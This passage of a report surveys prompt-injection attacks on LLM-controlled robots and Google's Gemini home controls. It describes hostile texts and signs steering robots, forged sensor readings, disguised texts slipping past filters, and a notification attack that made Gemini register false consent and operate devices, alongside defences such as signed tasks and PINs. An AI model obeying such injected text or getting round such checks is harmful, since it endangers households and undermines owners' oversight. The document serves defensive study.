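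The 61% probably understates how often DeepSeek would have followed the third text. In 15 of those 100 runs, its answer took more than eight seconds, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. Without them, the rate is 61 out of 85, or 72%.

Dorzhiev used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so repeating one text 100 times shows that the result is consistent, but not how many other texts would work. Repetition did matter for DeepSeek, which had followed the third text in all five initial runs. RoboPAIR (2024), an early automated search for prompts that make robots misbehave, reported 100% success with only five runs per test.

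The design made the task hard for the models because the legitimate instruction and the hostile one arrived in the same message, with no separate request from an owner to compare them with. A robot that takes orders only through its owner's phone would give the model more evidence of which instruction was legitimate.

Dorzhiev tested the camera route with five computer-generated images, one blurred, and the text-reading software recovered the wording of all five. To test the audio route, Dorzhiev converted three hostile texts to synthetic speech, transcribed each recording once and sent each transcript to DeepSeek 30 times. The attacks succeeded in 30, 30 and 29 runs, although the transcription had garbled most of the third text. In these tests, Dorzhiev did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker in a room or try any other model.

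### What the filter missed

Dorzhiev also built a filter to check text before it reached the model controlling the robot. Ordinary code blocked any message that named both zones, sent other messages containing known phrases or suspicious formatting to a second language model for judgement, and let the rest through.

The filter stopped all three original attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised texts, 30 times each. The robot went to the attacker's zone in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%.

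The results behind that average were almost all-or-nothing. One text succeeded 30 times, another 28 times, and the other 17 never. The filter missed five of the 19 texts, the two that succeeded and three that the controlling model ignored. The second language model never judged the two successful texts because the code had already passed them as clean.

The rule against naming both zones blocked at least 11 of the disguised texts, but it would be awkward in a home because harmless commands such as "Take the cup from the kitchen to the bedroom" also name two places. All 20 harmless commands in the test named only one zone, so the test could not reveal this problem.

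### Forged range readings

For the range-sensor tests, a program sent false distances over ROS 2. Other software grouped the 360 distances into eight directions and wrote a description that went into the part of the model's context reserved for the builder's instructions. Dorzhiev ran each of three false scans 30 times, again only with DeepSeek.

| False scan | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| An obstacle straight ahead | Turned left in all 30 runs |
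| Obstacles in all eight directions | Stopped in all 30 runs |
| Obstacles in every direction except straight ahead | Stopped in all 30 runs |

The filter could not stop the attack because it checked only messages from the camera and microphone. The hostile program supplied all the distances, and the simulator provided no live scan to check them against. The perfect success rate therefore shows that the model acts on the description it receives, as the builder designed it to.

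Dorzhiev concedes that anyone able to forge these messages on an unsecured ROS 2 network could also command the motors directly. Forging a sensor reading is mainly useful for hiding an attack. The robot's records would show it avoiding an obstacle, and a monitor that allows only movements the model has chosen would not detect the attack.

All three false scans showed obstacles that weren't there. Dorzhiev did not test the more dangerous case, a false scan showing a clear path. But the robot did drive forward when a scan showed clear space all round, so a false one would presumably have the same effect.

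### Printed signs in the laboratory

The closest published test of a false all-clear used printed signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed one small robot vehicle in front of another, so that the second should stop. They then put a sign on or beside the front vehicle to try to make the second vehicle's model continue. They scored the model's decisions on photographs from the second vehicle's camera.

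| Model | Chose to proceed with no sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one example, GPT-4o detected that the vehicle could hit something but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. A better camera would not have solved the problem, because detecting the obstacle was not what failed.

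*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) studies a robot arm that sorts plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. It reports 5,670 trials on photographs of a real workspace. The researchers combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless note with three arrangements of objects and three wordings of the owner's command, and asked each of three models for a plan ten times per combination. They scored the plans without moving the arm.

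The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the outcome the attacker wanted. Notes that looked like ordinary labels also never worked. Notes claiming official authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the owner's command.

Hostile notes succeeded against Gemini 41% of the time when the owner's command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21% when it simply said to put a fruit in the blue basket. The detailed command seems to be more vulnerable because it states a rule that the note can replace.

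The models' written explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. GPT-4o obeyed 77% of the notes it mentioned and Qwen obeyed 21%. Fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen mostly because it rejected more of the notes it mentioned, and partly because it mentioned them less often. The researchers tried three defences, and the table gives the attack success rate with each.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
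|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text was the most effective of the three defences, and none of them made the arm worse at this sorting task. But covering text would also stop a robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle or finding a labelled box in the garage. A builder could cover text by default and uncover it only for tasks that need it, which would leave those tasks vulnerable.

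### False alarms that stop a robot

A stranger can also exploit a robot's caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal gave four models household tasks, computer-generated pictures of rooms, and transcripts containing short false alarms. They recorded whether each model told a simulated robot to stop. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which are newer than most of those in the other robot studies.

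Averaged over all the alarms and defences, the attacks succeeded 2% to 14% of the time, depending on the model and how speech reached it, but the highest rate, in longer conversations, was 98.3%. Alarms about dangers that a camera could check mostly failed because the models could compare the claim with the picture. Attacks worked least often when the owner's commands arrived as text on a separate channel from the sound in the room.

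Telling a model to distrust sound reduced false stops, but it also made the model less responsive to real hazards. With some defences, the robot no longer stopped but kept acknowledging the alarm or calling for help instead of working. None of the seven sets of instructions Steinberg and Gal tested let the robot both do useful work and respond properly to danger.

For most hobby robots, an unnecessary stop is only a nuisance, so it would be reasonable to let anyone in the room stop the robot and accept some false alarms, provided that only the owner can restart it.

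### How an attack spreads between robots

If two robots use the same language model, one attack can affect both. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) reports 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini controlling one to three robots. In the team tests, the robots' task was to put food in a fridge, while hostile text was meant to make them break a mug and an egg. The researchers inserted this text directly into the task or into what a robot had supposedly seen, without using a camera.

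In the standard design, a single call to the model chooses actions for every robot, and the robots' observations appear in a fixed order. With two robots, hostile text in the first one's observations led the second to take a harmful action in all five runs. Text in the second one's observations never affected the first. The researchers attribute this difference to the order, because the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it processes the second robot's observations.

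In 13 of 30 team runs with an attack, the robots finished their task and also carried out the attacker's goal. An owner who checked only that the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

Giving each robot its own model call for choosing actions reduced the spread of the attack. In a repeat of the two-robot test, the attack spread in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. The robot with the hostile text in its own observations still followed it. The robots also shared a memory, and text written to exploit that memory reached the second robot in one run of five. There were too few runs to establish exact rates, but they clearly show that an attack can pass from one robot to another.

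### What the tests say about a robot at home

| Study | Setting | What the researchers scored | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev | Simulator | Movements of a simulated robot | Five, from small older models to DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Burbano and colleagues | Laboratory | Decisions on a robot vehicle's photographs | GPT-4o, InternVL 2.5 8B |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Laboratory | Plans based on photographs of a workspace | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B |
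| Steinberg and Gal | Computer-generated pictures of homes | Chosen actions | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and two open models |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Simulator | Movements of simulated robots | GPT-4o-mini |

None of these tests took place in an occupied home, and no harm to a household was reported. A robot in everyday use may see a sign for only a moment, at an angle or in poor light, which would probably make attacks with printed signs less successful. However, Burbano and colleagues found that their signs still worked when they varied the lighting and position.

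None of the studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may reject many of these texts. But hobbyists often choose a small model because it is cheap, answers quickly or runs offline, so the results for small and older models remain relevant to their robots.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that checking text for harmful language does not show whether a movement is physically safe. Five safeguards work outside the model.

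Authenticating ROS 2 messages keeps unknown programs from giving the robot orders. By default, ROS 2 does not check who sends a message. Its security tools, called SROS2, can give each program a cryptographic identity and encrypt its messages. The builder can also specify which topics each program may use, so the camera program can publish pictures but not wheel speeds. Dorzhiev notes that most robots run without these protections.

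**A short list of permitted actions** limits what the model can make the robot do. If the code accepts only "forward", "left", "right" and "stop", any other output cannot move the robot. The list should also fix the size of each action. "Forward 20 centimetres" is safer than "forward", which could keep the robot moving until another command arrives.

**Speed and force limits** belong in separate code that caps every command, whichever program sent it. Ideally this code runs on the motor controller, the small circuit board that drives the motors. If it runs as a ROS 2 program between the model and the motors, a forged message to the motors can bypass it. On a small robot, limiting the current to a motor also limits how hard the motor can push. For industrial robots that work beside people, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, which lists limits on force, pressure and energy based on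 the human body.

A timeout stops the motors if no new command arrives within a set time, so the robot doesn't keep rolling while a slow model decides. The timer must reset only when the model makes a new decision. Otherwise, a helper program that keeps repeating the last command would prevent the timeout from taking effect.

A physical stop button should cut power to the motors directly, because a button that sends a message through the robot's computer may fail when the computer does. An arm holding something heavy may also need a brake, since cutting its power may make it drop the load.

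### Checking each action against a signed task

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) develops a stricter version of the permitted-actions list. The owner approves and cryptographically signs a task that specifies the robot, actions, objects, places, numeric limits and time allowed. The model may suggest any action, but ordinary code rejects those outside the signed task. Text from a camera or microphone cannot change the task, so a sign announcing a new destination cannot authorize the robot to go there. A separate check tests whether each action is physically safe.

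In September 2026 they reported 240 attack trials. In each trial, one of two models received a task along with text meant to change that task. Half the trials used texts prepared in advance, and in the other half a second model rewrote the text after seeing the response.

| Model | Followed prepared texts | Followed rewritten texts | Unauthorised actions rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
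| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

The models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the code works as its designers intended whichever model it supervises. It is weaker evidence about robots, since the test used no simulator, running ROS 2 system or physical machine. The perfect score is also not surprising, because the researchers counted an action as unauthorised when it changed something the signed task protected, which is what the code checks for.

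Early on, the signed task for returning to base omitted a low-battery condition, so the code allowed an action that the researchers had meant to forbid. The code rejected the action once they added the condition. An owner who signs a vague or overly broad task would have the same problem.

A separate set of 18 hand-written actions tested whether the code blocked too much. The code rejected all 11 unauthorised actions and accepted all seven legitimate ones, whereas the physical-safety check alone accepted all 18. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the code would wrongly block an owner's commands.

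AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions if its own checks fail. Chepuri and Srivastava warn builders not to let a robot follow the model's unchecked commands when the checking program crashes. They also suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, so that the robot can still make itself safe if a check fails.

### When a false report says the path is clear

Suppose a two-kilogram robot is driving at 0.3 metres a second towards a toddler on the floor, and the model receives a false report that the path is clear. The report may come from a printed sign or a forged range reading. It may also be accidental, if the sensor's beam passes over the child's hand.

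| Safeguard | Does it prevent the collision? | What else it does in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Only if the report is a forged message from a program without permission to send it | Nothing against a sign or a sensor's mistake |
| Short list of actions | No, because going forward is on the list | Limits the distance covered by each command, if the builder has fixed it |
| Speed and force limits | No | Weaken the impact and leave more time to react |
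| Timeout | No, as long as the model keeps choosing to go forward | Stops the robot if the model or network stalls |
| Physical stop button | Only if someone notices and reaches it in time | Stops the motors whatever the software commands |

Speed limits help whatever the source of the false report. A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a two-kilogram robot has 0.09 joules at 0.3 metres a second and 1 joule at 1 metre a second. A lower speed also gives people more time to react. If an adult needs two seconds to reach the stop button, the robot travels 60 centimetres in that time at the lower speed and two metres at the higher one.

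AuthGuard-R would probably allow the collision if the false report were a forged range reading, because moving forward is part of the signed task and the system treats its trusted sensors as correct. It would do better against a sign if the separate safety check relied on the range sensor and ignored text from the camera, because the sensor would still detect the child.

None of the five safeguards checks whether the report is true. A bumper switch or second range sensor can do so if it is wired directly to the motor controller and can stop the wheels without the model or ROS 2. A bumper acts only on contact, so the robot still needs a low speed limit to keep that contact gentle. Near stairs, the robot also needs a downward-facing sensor with the same direct connection, because it would fall just as far at low speed.

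## What consumer platforms do to limit the damage

Buyers of a home assistant rely on the checks the company built and the settings it offers, whereas hobbyists can add their own safeguards, such as a bumper switch wired straight to a robot's motors. Google's checks are the easiest to judge, because Google has described each layer and researchers have twice got past them to operate home devices. Amazon, Apple and Samsung set their own rules, so Google's strengths and faults may not apply to Alexa+, Siri or SmartThings.

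### Three ways to reach the same devices

Google lets people control home devices through a language model in three products: the Gemini app on a phone; Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays; and Ask Home, a search bar in the Google Home app that accepts requests in ordinary language. The table draws on Google's help page for the phone app and on its pages *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* and *Learn more about Ask Home*. "Not stated" means the product's help page doesn't cover the point.

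| Question | Gemini phone app | Gemini for Home on speakers | Ask Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which devices may the model operate? | Lights, outlets, heating, fans, window coverings, televisions, vacuums and other appliances | "Smart home controls", with no list | Devices in the home, with no list |
| Which actions need a PIN or an unlocked phone? | The app does not carry out security actions that need a PIN. Some other actions work on a locked phone if the owner allows it | Not stated | PINs not stated. Only administrators aged 18 or over can control devices |
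| Does reading untrusted content restrict later actions? | Partly, according to Google's security statements and SafeBreach's tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is the user told? | Yes, when a defence blocks suspicious content | Past commands appear in Home History | Users can ask what it remembers |
| Can the user undo an action? | No general undo described | No general undo described | Users can delete saved information |
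| What can the owner switch off? | The whole connection to Google Home, and use on the lock screen | Some features, but not Gemini itself | Not stated |

Connecting the phone app gives Gemini access to every home and device that the account can reach, including any added or shared later. Someone who connects it to dim the lamps and later buys motorised blinds also gives Gemini access to the blinds. The help page describes no way to choose individual devices, which Home Assistant allows through its list of exposed devices.

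Once someone switches a home's speakers to Gemini for Home, everyone in the household can use it immediately. Compatible speakers added later also use it, and the home cannot go back to Google Assistant. Household managers can limit searches of camera history to people whose voices the system recognises. Google's help page does not describe a similar limit on who can operate devices.

Ask Home has the strictest rule about who may use it, which makes sense because paying subscribers can also use it to create automations.

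### Where Google requires a PIN

For actions that could let in an intruder, Google relies partly on the companies that make the devices. Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets out what those companies must do to have a product certified. They must require a PIN for:

- switching a camera on or off
- opening a door, garage, gate or window
- unlocking a lock
- disarming an alarm
- restarting, updating or controlling a router

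Google Assistant first sends the command without a PIN, and the manufacturer's server rejects it and replies that a PIN is required. Google Assistant then asks the user for the PIN and resends the command with it. The manufacturer's server checks the PIN before it moves the bolt.

Requiring a code is a strong defense against prompt injection. Hostile text might cause a model to send the first command, but it cannot supply a code the attacker doesn't know. The check also runs as ordinary software on another company's computers, so manipulating the model does not change the result.

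Manufacturers can also use a weaker check, in which the assistant asks aloud for confirmation and the user answers yes or no. Google recommends against this for security devices. It can still help with heating, because the question can include the setting, such as 28 degrees for an air conditioner. If the assistant had picked up a false preference for a hot bedroom, the owner would at least hear the temperature before answering.

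The list of devices that require a PIN covers intrusion risks but not heating risks. Boilers, heaters and lamps need no PIN, so two of the three physical results in the calendar study did not depend on a loophole in these rules.

The Gemini phone app is stricter than the rules for manufacturers. For an action such as unlocking a door, it opens the Google Home app or links to it instead of asking for the PIN, and the user has to operate the control by hand.

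### How a window could fall outside the bar

Google's earlier notice gave locks, doors and gates as examples of barred devices but did not mention windows. Gemini could also operate window coverings. In November 2024, Willison predicted in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* that security researchers would soon have "a lot of fun" with the feature. Nassi and colleagues reported their window-opening attack to Google less than four months later.

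Yet Google's rules for manufacturers do cover windows. If a device is registered as a window and its maker follows the rules, opening it requires a PIN, and the phone app should refuse. It is unclear how the researchers' window was registered. The motor may have been listed as a blind, a curtain or a plain switch, none of which requires a PIN. The connection between the motor and Google Home may never have been certified. Google may also have added windows to the list later, since the rules are undated.

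If the first explanation is correct, improving the model could not fix the weakness, because the PIN requirement depends on a label and Google's software cannot detect what a motor is attached to. A motor that opens a skylight and one that raises a blind can accept the same two commands, and a smart plug can power almost anything. An owner can check whether a device is protected by asking the assistant to open it and seeing whether it refuses or asks for a code.

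The phone app's current help page gives only one example of a barred action, unlocking a door. It lists shutters among the things Gemini is allowed to open, although a shutter over a ground-floor window may be there to keep burglars out.

### Google's layers, one at a time

In June 2025 Google described its defence against indirect prompt injection as a specially trained model with five further layers around it. If an invitation arrived with a title containing an instruction for Gemini to open a window, each layer would act at a different point.

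The first defense is **training**. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks to make it more likely to ignore them. Google DeepMind (2025) found manual searching for weaknesses too slow, so it built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find them. Training makes the model less likely to obey a malicious title, but the model can still do so.

**Classifiers** are separate models that look for malicious instructions in material such as emails and files before Gemini answers. The system removes any material that looks hostile and answers from the rest, or blocks the answer if all of it looks hostile. In the example, the hostile title would never reach the orchestrator, and the user would hear about the day's other appointments. Google built the classifiers with a collection of attacks gathered partly by paying outside researchers, so they should work best against attacks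 that resemble known ones.

**Reminders**, which Google calls "security thought reinforcement", are instructions placed around the content, telling the model to stick to the user's task and ignore any orders in the material. They are easy to add, but the model may still follow the attack because it receives both as text in the same context. A similar reminder stopped most, but not all, of the printed-note attacks on GPT-4o in the robot-arm tests.

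**Link and image restrictions** protect information more than devices, and they wouldn't stop an attacker from using Gemini to open a window. Google uses its Safe Browsing database to identify suspicious links and removes them from Gemini's answers. Gemini also doesn't display images from outside addresses, because fetching an image can send private data to the server that hosts it.

**Confirmation** is the most important layer for a device. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it finds and asks the user to confirm. In its later response to Nassi and colleagues, Google described using confirmation more widely, for risky operations that involve Workspace data, more than one app, or device control. Neither statement lists specific device actions, so an owner cannot tell whether opening the blinds or starting the boiler requires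 confirmation.

**Notices** appear to the user when a defence has stopped something, and link to an explanation. They help people recognise failed attacks, but an attack that the other layers miss would not produce one.

Google doesn't say how often each layer misses an attack, and the benefit of combining layers depends on whether they miss the same ones. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three (0.1³). If they all missed the same attacks, such as those with unusual wording, one in ten would. Training, classifiers and reminders all depend on how a model interprets text, so their misses are probably related. Confirmation relies on a person's judgement, which should fail for different reasons.

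### A consent the user did not knowingly give

SafeBreach's notification research is the best public test of that layer. SafeBreach's researcher began by retrying the delayed instructions from the calendar study. Gemini refused every time, which was evidence that Google's first repair had worked.

The researcher then found another route through notifications from messaging apps. Gemini's check recorded consent that the user had not knowingly given, and Gemini then operated home devices. Any app that can send notifications to the phone could have delivered the hostile text, so an attacker did not need to use the victim's calendar or email.

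The new attack also reached Gemini's memory and scheduled tasks, saving a false name for the user and setting up a daily task that read recent messages. SafeBreach's team had failed to reach either function with the delayed instructions in the calendar study, and suspected that Google guarded these long-term functions more strictly. A stricter check did not stop the new attack, presumably because it tested for the user's agreement and the user appeared to have agreed.

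SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days later, that improved classifiers had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published the work on 3 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls the flaw especially concerning when people use Gemini hands-free, for instance while driving. Neither account reports an attack on a real household.

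The fault was in how Gemini decides that a user has agreed, but the fix SafeBreach describes is a better classifier, which can remove a hostile notification before it influences the conversation. SafeBreach mentions no change to how Gemini judges consent, so the false consent might work again if new wording got past the classifier. Google has since written that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

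### Was the 2025 forecast too optimistic?

Nassi and colleagues predicted that getting past good defences would require AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of how the defences worked and several months of preparation. SafeBreach's researcher instead worked out from Gemini's responses how the check probably behaved. Google had not deployed the exact set of defences that the prediction assumed, so this result does not show that the prediction was wrong.

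| Defence assumed in the forecast | What Google is known to have had |
|---|---|
| Separate contexts for the agents | Not mentioned in Google's statements about its defences |
| Confirmation before a chain of tools or agents | Blocks on chains started by injected text, and wider confirmation |
| Fixed rules checking what enters and leaves each agent | Trained classifiers, plus checks on links |
| Restriction or confirmation of actions after reading outside data | Confirmation of risky actions, with no published rule tied to outside data |
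| Comparison of planned actions with and without the outside text | Nothing published |

Adding the missing defences might not have been enough. Three of the five (the limit on chains, the rule for actions after reading outside data, and the comparison of plans) can end by asking the user for consent. If an attacker can make the system register false consent, all three become weaker. The forecast treated them as obstacles that add up, although the same attack could weaken them all.

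Nassi and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the fourth defence, in which the assistant cannot save anything to memory, or start another agent, after using a tool that brings in outside data. This would have kept the false name out of memory whatever the user replied. However, the assistant would also refuse some genuine requests, such as turning on the porch light after a friend messages that they are on the way.

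The researchers' own likelihood scale gives a rough idea of how far off the forecast was. If the notification attack took months to prepare and needed only ordinary equipment, an expert, a contact detail for the victim and a common request by the user, its average score is 11 ÷ 6, or 1.83, which counts as "likely". The forecast was 1.17, or "unlikely". One point less on any factor would lower the result to "moderately likely". These inputs are guesses, especially the preparation time, because SafeBreach does not say how long the work took. It reported the attack about nine weeks after Google described its defences, but some of those defences may have gone live earlier.

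Finding the method took expertise. The researcher worked for a security company that had already attacked Gemini once, and most burglars or angry neighbours could not have done the same work. After publication, though, less skilled people can copy the method, so repairing the flaw before SafeBreach published was very important.

### What a question to the user can and cannot do

Confirmation is useful despite the notification research. Someone who asks about tomorrow's appointments and sees "Open the bedroom window?" has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. Confirmation also catches honest errors, such as a misheard word.

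Since November 2026, Gemini can ask which device the user means when several match a request (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*). This should reduce mistakes, but it is a weak defence against an attack. For example, Gemini might ask which window to open without checking whether the user wants one open.

Confirmation prompts become less useful when there are too many of them. Someone who approves 20 genuine actions a day will have said yes 7,300 times in a year before a hostile one arrives. The limit on chains would add more prompts, because Nassi and colleagues want a new confirmation for each additional tool the same agent uses. A request to lower the blinds, dim the lights and start the vacuum could then require two extra confirmations.

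However, release notes from Google (2026) describe changes in April to reduce unnecessary questions and in May to let people combine more actions in one command. Both changes make sense for lamps and timers. They also suggest that confirmation will remain in a consumer product only if Google reserves it for rare actions with serious consequences, such as opening a window or acting on a device just after reading a stranger's message.

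Some people need to open doors by voice. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's user forum, ElPell asked whether Gemini would be able to control them in future, and worried about no longer being able to open a garage from the car. Another user wanted to open a garage by voice and PIN while riding a motorcycle. A Google specialist told ElPell that Gemini doesn't support unlocking doors or opening garage doors, and suggested using the Google Home app by hand or going back to Google Assistant on the watch. Homes that have moved their speakers to Gemini for Home can't go back to Google Assistant on those speakers.

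A blanket ban inconveniences those users, but for someone who cannot easily use their hands, it may remove the only way to open their own front door without help.

Restrictions on voice commands can also block actions that make a home safer. The smart lock maker Nuki says its customers currently can't lock or unlock a door by voice through Google Home, and attributes this to the switch to Gemini and its limit on PINs. Google's rules for manufacturers require a PIN only for unlocking. A mistaken command to lock the door might shut someone out, but it would not let a burglar in.

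**Spoken answers are ambiguous** because a "yes" does not specify which question it answers. On a speaker with Google's Continued Conversation turned on, Gemini keeps listening for a few seconds after it answers, without needing the wake word, so it could hear a "yes" meant for someone else in the kitchen. Speaker recognition would not solve this, because it can identify who said "yes" but not what that person thought they were agreeing to.

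Requiring the user to restate the action, as in "open the bedroom window", would make accidental consent less likely. A PIN would too, but guests can overhear a spoken PIN, and if the model receives it, the PIN becomes text in the model's context. Entering the PIN on a screen that the model cannot read would avoid both problems.

### A separate screen, a countdown or an undo button

Other designs rely less on a spoken answer. They suit different devices, so a platform could use several of them.

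| Method | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on a separate screen | Windows, locks, new automations | The user cannot use a screen at that moment, or approves without reading |
| Countdown with a cancel button | Blinds, heating and appliances while someone is at home | Everyone is out, asleep or too far away to cancel |
| Notice with an undo button | Lights, temperature settings, saved memories | The harm happens before anyone responds |

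**Approval on a separate screen** would most directly address the fault that SafeBreach found, provided that ordinary software writes the question. If the tool call names the bedroom window, the software should show "Open bedroom window" in a fixed format, with nothing added by the model. The user would then read a description taken from the same tool call that the system records as approved. Hostile text could still make the question appear, but it could not disguise the action being approved.

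Google already has parts of this design. Under its rules for manufacturers, PINs and confirmations appear on the screen when the user isn't speaking to the assistant, and the phone app sends people to the Google Home app to unlock a door. Requiring an unlocked phone would add some evidence of who is approving, but the owner would lose some of the convenience of Gemini on the lock screen.

A countdown announces an action and gives people time to cancel it. Nassi and colleagues recommend it for attacks that get past every other defence. They left it out of their forecast because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Unlike a question on the owner's phone, a spoken countdown also warns children, lodgers and guests in the room. A ten-second delay would be tolerable for a window that someone opens once a day but very irritating for a light switch.

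Undo works only if people know something has happened, so Nassi and colleagues pair it with a notice of every completed action. Their example is a button that closes the windows after the assistant has opened them. Undo repairs nearly all the damage when the device is a lamp, but closing a window may be too late to keep out an intruder, and turning off a boiler doesn't recover the fuel it burned. Gemini for Home's history of commands is less useful than a notice, because people have to suspect a problem before they look.

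Saved information is easier to reverse. Ask Home users can ask what it remembers and tell it to forget everything. Except during set-up, it saves information only if the user explicitly requests or confirms it. The rule is sensible but depends on the same kind of consent that SafeBreach obtained falsely from Gemini's voice assistant. SafeBreach did not report testing Ask Home, so it is unclear whether the same weakness existed there.

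### Approving a rule instead of an action

A user who approves an automation once can authorise an action every night for years. Google has partly dealt with this by letting owners create automations that arm a security system but not ones that disarm it. It introduced the arming option in January 2026 with the note "no disarm yet", which suggests that it may allow disarming later (Google, 2026). Google's *Bring home the magic of Gemini* gives locking the doors at bedtime as an example of an automation that people can request in ordinary language. If either automation runs at the wrong time, the house is harder to enter.

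The January update also let automations open blinds and start washers, dryers and coffee machines, but not smart ovens. Google doesn't say whether it left ovens out for safety, but doing so prevents one of the more dangerous mistakes.

Since May 2026, owners have also been able to set automations that trigger other home devices when a camera sees an event they have described, such as a delivery or a red BMW entering the driveway. A stranger may be able to set off such an automation without prompt injection, just by matching the description. If the blinds open whenever a delivery arrives, anyone carrying a parcel to the door might open them. Google advises owners to describe only things the camera can see clearly, and to turn on recognition of familiar faces if they want an automation for a particular person. That should reduce accidents, but owners still need to choose actions that would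 do no harm if the wrong person triggered them.

Keverenge reports that in November 2026 Google began letting early-access users connect outside personal agents that can create and update household automations through MCP. Google's classifiers inspect what Gemini reads, but another company's agent may read its user's email and web pages with different defences, or hardly any, and then write a rule for the home. The rule would keep running after the agent had stopped, with no model to detect an attack and no person to review each action.

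Keverenge does not say which devices these automations may operate, or whether the owner must approve each one. A separate approval screen would help more here than for a single command. It could show the finished rule's trigger, devices and running times in a fixed format, and require approval again whenever an agent changes any of them.

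## What guidance exists for people who build their own

Someone who connects a language model to their own home has to decide which devices it can operate, what it can read and when it must ask for permission. Advice on these decisions is scattered. Home Assistant's documentation mostly explains how to connect things, security agencies and AI companies write mostly for organisations, and product laws apply mainly to companies that sell devices.

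### Home Assistant's own advice

Home Assistant publishes a security checklist for owners, though it does not mention AI. It recommends strong passwords, multi-factor login, monthly updates, and giving administrator access only to accounts that need it. For access from outside the home, it recommends a protected connection instead of opening the system directly to the internet.

An AI app makes remote access harder to limit. According to Home Assistant, Claude and the web version of ChatGPT connect from their companies' servers, so the home's system must be accessible from the internet. The checklist also suggests a VPN, a private connection between the owner's devices, but that would not normally let those apps connect. An owner who had kept the system private may therefore open it to the internet to use a chatbot.

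Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that owners choose which devices the voice assistant can control, so that nobody accidentally operates a lock or garage door by voice. *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests giving the assistant access to the sensor that detects whether a door is closed, but not to the lock. The assistant can then answer "Is the front door shut?" but cannot unlock the door.

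Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* also recommends exposing the bare minimum of devices, but for different reasons. A longer list takes longer to search and makes each request to a paid model more expensive. An owner with a fast computer and a free local model could reasonably conclude that this advice doesn't apply to them.

Neither the set-up instructions for web search nor those for connecting outside MCP tools warn about prompt injection. Home Assistant's *OpenAI* offers web search and device control as options for the same agent, mentions no restriction on using both, and lists no known limitations.

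Volunteers have begun to build stricter controls. *Mesa-core*, a post on Home Assistant's forum, introduces a code library that takes a device and an action and returns a decision to allow the action, ask the user first or refuse. Developers of MCP servers can add the library to their own software. It presumably protects a home only if the server calls it before every action and the owner has no other server that runs without it.

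### Guidance written for organisations

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre is unusual in listing people with connected smart homes among those at risk from AI agents. It recommends giving an agent the fewest tools and permissions it needs, treating all outside content as untrusted, and requiring approval for irreversible changes. Some of its other advice, such as training staff and restricting who can add plugins, is meant for organisations. A household can adapt most of this by keeping a list of connected services and letting only one person add to it.

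The centre draws on OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications includes "Excessive Agency", which means giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. A model that can open a garage door without asking fits this description. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, also covers memory poisoning. Both lists are mainly for people who develop or secure applications.

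The 2025 versions of the MCP specification recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. They also require apps to distrust a tool's labels unless the labels come from a trusted server. Home Assistant's read-only setting relies on such labels. MCP's separate security guidance is mostly for developers, and much of it concerns logins and access tokens.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for organisations that manage AI risks and a separate security baseline for consumer devices, mainly for manufacturers. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that outsiders can trick the model into misusing its access. This advice is easier to apply at home.

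OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for corporate security teams, explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised. The same is true of a long-lived Home Assistant token.

### What the law requires in December 2026

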